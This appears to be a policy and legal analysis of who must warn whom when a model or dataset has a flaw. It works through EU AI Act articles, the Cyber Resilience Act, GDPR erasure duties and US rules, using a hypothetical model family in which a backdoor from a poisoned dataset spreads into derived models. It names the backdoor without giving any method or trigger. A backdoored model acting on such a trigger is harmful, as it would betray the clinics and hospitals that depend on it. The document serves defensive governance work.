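Withdrawing a model takes almost no computing, but every user has to find a replacement. It makes sense when the risk is serious and no other repair will be ready soon, or when nobody is left to make one. It may also be the only adequate response when people object to how the model was made. A filter on Stable Diffusion 1.5 could block some abusive images, but the model would still have been trained on a dataset containing links to abuse material.

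After removing B's weights, the lab should keep B's page up and state there the reason for the removal, the affected commits and a suitable replacement. Keeping the page would also preserve the record of B's place in the family tree. The lab could then search other hubs for files with B's hash and ask their hosts to remove them or add the same notice.

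## Who is legally required to warn whom?

A lab that withdraws B can explain why on B's page, but usually no law requires it to. European Union law comes closest, since it already requires some companies to report faults in AI and software products, and more duties start in 2027 and 2028. Most of these reports go to an authority or a customer. Usually nobody is legally required to warn an owner who downloaded a model for free and built on it.

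### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI models and the finished products that contain them, which it calls AI systems. A provider develops a model or system and releases it under its own name, and a deployer uses a system. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applications or act as a safety component in a regulated product.

Another set of duties concerns general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test: the model can generate language, images or video, and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The usual estimate for a language model is six operations per weight for each token of training text. If B has 30 billion weights and learned from 5 trillion tokens, that makes

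6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³,

so B would count. It would still be well below 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" and adds further duties.

The Commission considers the company the provider of a new general-purpose model only if fine-tuning B takes more than a third of the compute used to train B. Training a small adapter takes a tiny fraction of that. But the company can still be the provider of an AI system if it builds F into a product.

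| Article | Who must tell whom | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Provider of a high-risk system tells distributors, importers and, where applicable, deployers | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | Repair or withdrawal must start immediately; none stated for the notice | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 25(2) | Original provider of a system tells whoever turned it into a high-risk one | The change of provider | None stated | Same |
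| 25(4) | Supplier of a model or component tells the provider of a high-risk system | Set by written agreement | Set by written agreement | Same |
| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model tells those who build systems with it | Their intention to use the model | None stated, but documents must stay current | 2 August 2025 (2027 for older models) |
| 55 | Provider of a systemic-risk model tells the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 (2027 for older models) |
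| 73 | Provider of a high-risk system tells national authorities | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |

The duties in Articles 20 and 25 were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, in a copy of the Act hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the duties apply from December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring. They apply to safety components of regulated products from August 2028.

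Article 73 wasn't postponed, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were, so probably no one has a clear duty to report an incident under Article 73 yet.

Article 20 will be the Act's closest equivalent to a product recall. Suppose the company sells clinics a high-risk system containing F and learns about the backdoor. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, it will have to repair, disable, withdraw or recall the system and tell its distributors and, where applicable, the clinics. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must also investigate and inform the authorities. These duties apply when a system breaches the Act's requirements. A backdoor would probably be a breach, since those requirements include cybersecurity, but a wrong answer in a test set might not be.

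A further exemption covers high-risk systems already on sale. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit before the new rules start, it can keep selling the same system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage providers from replacing a flawed base model, because they would lose the exemption if the replacement counted as a significant change.

### What suppliers must tell the people who build on their work

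Article 25 covers products that pass from one company to another. If a developer sells a general office assistant and a customer adapts it to rank job applicants, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and the original developer must cooperate with it. Since the July 2026 amendments, the European Commission's *Article 25* page has listed "known limitations and failure modes" among the developer's required disclosures, which would include a known backdoor. However, the developer has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, which it can easily do in the terms of use.

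The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with each supplier of a model, tool or component on what information and help the supplier will give. The agreement could require the supplier to report new flaws within a week, for example, but the Act doesn't require such a clause.

For general-purpose models, the main duty is to provide documentation. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the lab to keep that documentation up to date, make it available to anyone who intends to build a system with B, and give them a good understanding of B's limitations. A lab that knew about the backdoor and left it out would arguably be breaking this rule. But the minimum contents listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* cover matters like file formats, licences and the origin of training data, and don't include known flaws.

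The company may also miss an update to a document it read a year ago. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers adds a little. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, companies that sign the code will normally answer a builder's request for necessary extra information within 14 days. They will also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after release, which could help someone find out what went into an old copy of B. But the 14 days start only when a builder asks, and a builder has no particular reason to ask about a flaw it hasn't heard of.

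Even this duty mostly does not apply when a lab releases a model openly. Article 53 exempts models under a free and open-source licence if the weights and information about their design and use are public, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The lab must still publish a summary of its training content, which might reveal that B learned from D.

The open-source exception in Article 25 is narrower. It covers free tools and components but excludes general-purpose models. *Recital 89* encourages developers who benefit from this exception to publish model cards and data sheets anyway. Read literally, the article would require a volunteer who gives away Q to make a written agreement with any hospital that builds a high-risk system on it, which the volunteer can't do without knowing who has Q.

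Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes limiting the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would collect what it needs from its own suppliers and pass it on. This is probably the most workable reading for companies that buy from one another. It would leave out the hospital, which has no contract with anyone in the chain. (The project behind the paper had support from Apple and Microsoft, among others, which would have fewer duties under this reading.)

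### Incidents and the new ban

Under the EU AI Act, providers must report serious incidents to authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* covers the largest general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Article 73* covers high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) states that the aim is to give authorities an early warning of harmful patterns. An authority that receives a report under Article 73 must take appropriate measures within seven days, and could choose to alert others. Neither article requires the provider to tell the owners of related models. A backdoor that the provider finds in testing, before it has hurt anyone, may not count as an incident.

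Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. For providers, the ban covers systems intended for that purpose and those that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material because they lack adequate safeguards. The July regulation mentions data cleaning as a possible safeguard. A company offering an image generator based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 might now have to correct or withdraw it, but the ban doesn't require the company to tell the owners of derived models why.

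### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident.

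The manufacturer sends these reports through a single platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, of the problem and what they can do about it. If the manufacturer is too slow, the response team can inform users itself. So a clinic could already be entitled to a direct warning under this law.

According to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the reporting duty applies no matter when the manufacturer sold the product, even after support has ended. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws, but a customer complaint or a news report can start the reporting period.

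The "actively exploited" condition is hard to meet because it requires reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares it with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" that the US government tracks. If the lab discovers B's backdoor in its own tests, the flaw doesn't meet this condition until somebody uses it. But the discovery that an outsider had tampered with D might count as a severe incident.

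From 11 December 2027, when most of the Act's other duties start, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will have to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, even if it is open source, and deal with the problem in its own product. The text is in *Chapter II*, a copy from another law firm, Hannes Snellman. The supplier of the hospital's appointment system would therefore have to tell scanreader's maintainers about a flaw, but would have no duty to tell the other companies that use scanreader.

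Manufacturers will also have to keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the components they use directly. When they release a security update, they will have to publish what it fixes. They must generally support a product for at least five years, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains.

It is unclear whether the Act covers B on its own. The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code, and a weights file consists mainly of numbers. Like a photograph, it does nothing until a program opens it, but unlike a photograph, it also determines what the program does, much as code would. The case for counting a GGUF file as software is stronger because its chat template is a small program. The case is weakest for a dataset.

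The Commission adopted guidance in July 2026 that, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, seeks to clarify when software falls within the Act. The guidance isn't legally binding, so a court could take a different view.

The uncertainty matters less once somebody builds B into a product such as an appointment system, which is software whatever B is. Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* quotes the definition of a vulnerability as a flaw in the product "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". A backdoor in B could easily meet that definition, but mislabelled training data usually wouldn't.

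Giving a product away doesn't automatically exempt its maker, because the Act's definition of a manufacturer includes those who market products free of charge. However, the Act exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Volunteers and hobbyists would normally be exempt, but a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers might not be.

### A duty that already follows data downstream

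Data protection law has a better model for an alert from upstream in Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. An organisation that erases or corrects someone's personal data, or restricts its use, must tell every recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the organisation must also name the recipients.

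Article 17 also covers data that an organisation has made public. If the organisation has to erase the data, it must take reasonable steps, given the cost and available technology, to tell others using the data that the person it is about wants links and copies erased too.

In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a subscriber who no longer wanted to be listed in telephone directories published by Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company. The court held that the regulator could require Proximus to inform both the phone company that had supplied the subscriber's details and the other directory publishers to which Proximus had passed them.

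Suppose the lab erases a patient's record from D at the patient's request. The lab must tell the recipients it knows about. If they erase the record too, they must tell their own recipients, so the notice can reach users the lab doesn't know about. If D were an open download with no list of users, the lab could probably rely on the exception for cases where notifying recipients is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. LAION would find it harder to rely on that exception now that it asks people who want Re-LAION-5B for their details.

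The duty covers only personal data, so it wouldn't require a warning about poisoned documents or leaked test questions. It also applies less clearly to models than to datasets. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that whether a trained model contains personal data has to be decided case by case. If B can't reproduce the patient's record, the lab may not have to tell the company anything.

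### The United States

The United States has no general rule like Article 19. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has instead ordered individual companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Such an order can remove the original model, but the duty to delete falls on the named company, and outsiders who have built on the model may never hear about the order.

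The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, reached further downstream. The pharmacy chain had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them, and direct third parties to do the same. This shows that a regulator can require downstream notice, but the FTC has to bring a case first, and the order comes long after the data has spread.

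Some states have gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most compute-intensive models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Another California law that took effect the same month requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. The summary could help an outsider connect D with B, but neither law requires the lab to warn the company.

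Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, would have required a developer that discovered a risk of discrimination in a high-risk system to tell the attorney general and all known deployers and other developers of the system within 90 days. Legislators later postponed the law, so its original text is more useful as a model for other states than as evidence of what developers must do now. Public agencies can also require warnings in their contracts, but those terms protect only the agency that signs.

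### The duties in the example family

The table applies the EU rules to the example family, assuming that everyone is in the EU. The lab gives away D, B and S under open licences, B has no systemic risk, and the hospital uses P for a high-risk purpose. The flaw is the backdoor from D, which nobody has exploited yet, and no personal data is involved. For comparison, the table also includes a clinic that buys a product containing F.

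| Link | Who could warn whom | Duty now | Duty once the postponed rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| D → B and B → S | The lab owns both ends | No warning needed | No warning needed |
| B → F | Lab to company | **None** | Possibly, by written agreement, if F is part of a high-risk system |
| S → M | Lab to university | **None** | **None** |
| F → Q | Company to volunteer | **None** | **None** |
| F → G | Company to hobbyist | **None** | **None** |
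| M → G | University to hobbyist | **None** | **None** |
| Q → P | Volunteer to hospital | **None** | Doubtful, for lack of a contract |
| F → clinic | Company to customer | **None** until somebody exploits the flaw | Yes, if the product is high-risk and the flaw breaks the Act |

A few more duties would apply under different assumptions. If B were a closed commercial model, the lab would already have to give the company up-to-date documentation. If an attacker used the backdoor against the clinic's product, the company would have 24 hours to warn the authorities and would also have to inform affected users. If the lab had erased personal data from D or S, it would have to report the erasure to the recipients it knew of. None of these changes would give the volunteer or the hobbyist a right to be told about a backdoor.

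### Should the duty be wider?

The main argument for a wider duty is that the lab may be the only one who knows about the flaw, and the website experiment suggests warnings matter most in that situation. Emailing known recipients and publishing an advisory would cost the lab very little compared with retraining B.

It also makes sense to put the duty on the lab. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) bases the division of duties partly on who controls a risk, who can foresee it and who benefits. The lab has a stronger obligation on all three grounds than a volunteer who compressed someone else's model.

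Schnurr acknowledges that suppliers may know about emerging risks that the builders of high-risk systems don't. But suppliers often don't know who those builders are, and a supplier with many customers could get so many vague requests that the legitimate ones are delayed. If the duties look uncertain or excessive, suppliers may refuse to let anyone use their models in high-risk areas, including some, like medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

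Volunteers would probably just stop publishing. Someone who quantizes hundreds of models in their spare time can't monitor every parent model for flaws. Even a rule meant for companies could deter them if its scope were unclear.

A duty to warn could also discourage disclosure. If the duty starts when a lab learns of a flaw, the lab has a reason not to test its old models. Fear of lawsuits would still encourage statements as uninformative as Runway's. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by treating a credible outside report as knowledge of the flaw and by specifying that a prompt warning isn't an admission of liability, though some companies would still avoid testing.

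Schnurr suggests that suppliers could give especially sensitive information, including details of vulnerabilities, to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of to the customer. That makes sense for a trigger phrase, but an alert would fail its purpose if the customer never learned that the flaw existed.

These objections are strong against a rule that everyone must warn everyone downstream, which hardly anyone could obey, but much weaker against a limited duty on organisations that release models or datasets as part of their business. Once such an organisation knew of a specific, serious flaw, it would have to publish an advisory naming the affected versions and tell the recipients it could identify with reasonable effort. Commercial recipients would pass the warning on to their own customers. Volunteers would only have to name the parent model on their pages.

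Under that rule, the lab would have to write to the company if it had the company's address, and the company would have to write to the clinic. Nobody would have to write to the hospital, but there would be an advisory for its nightly check to find.
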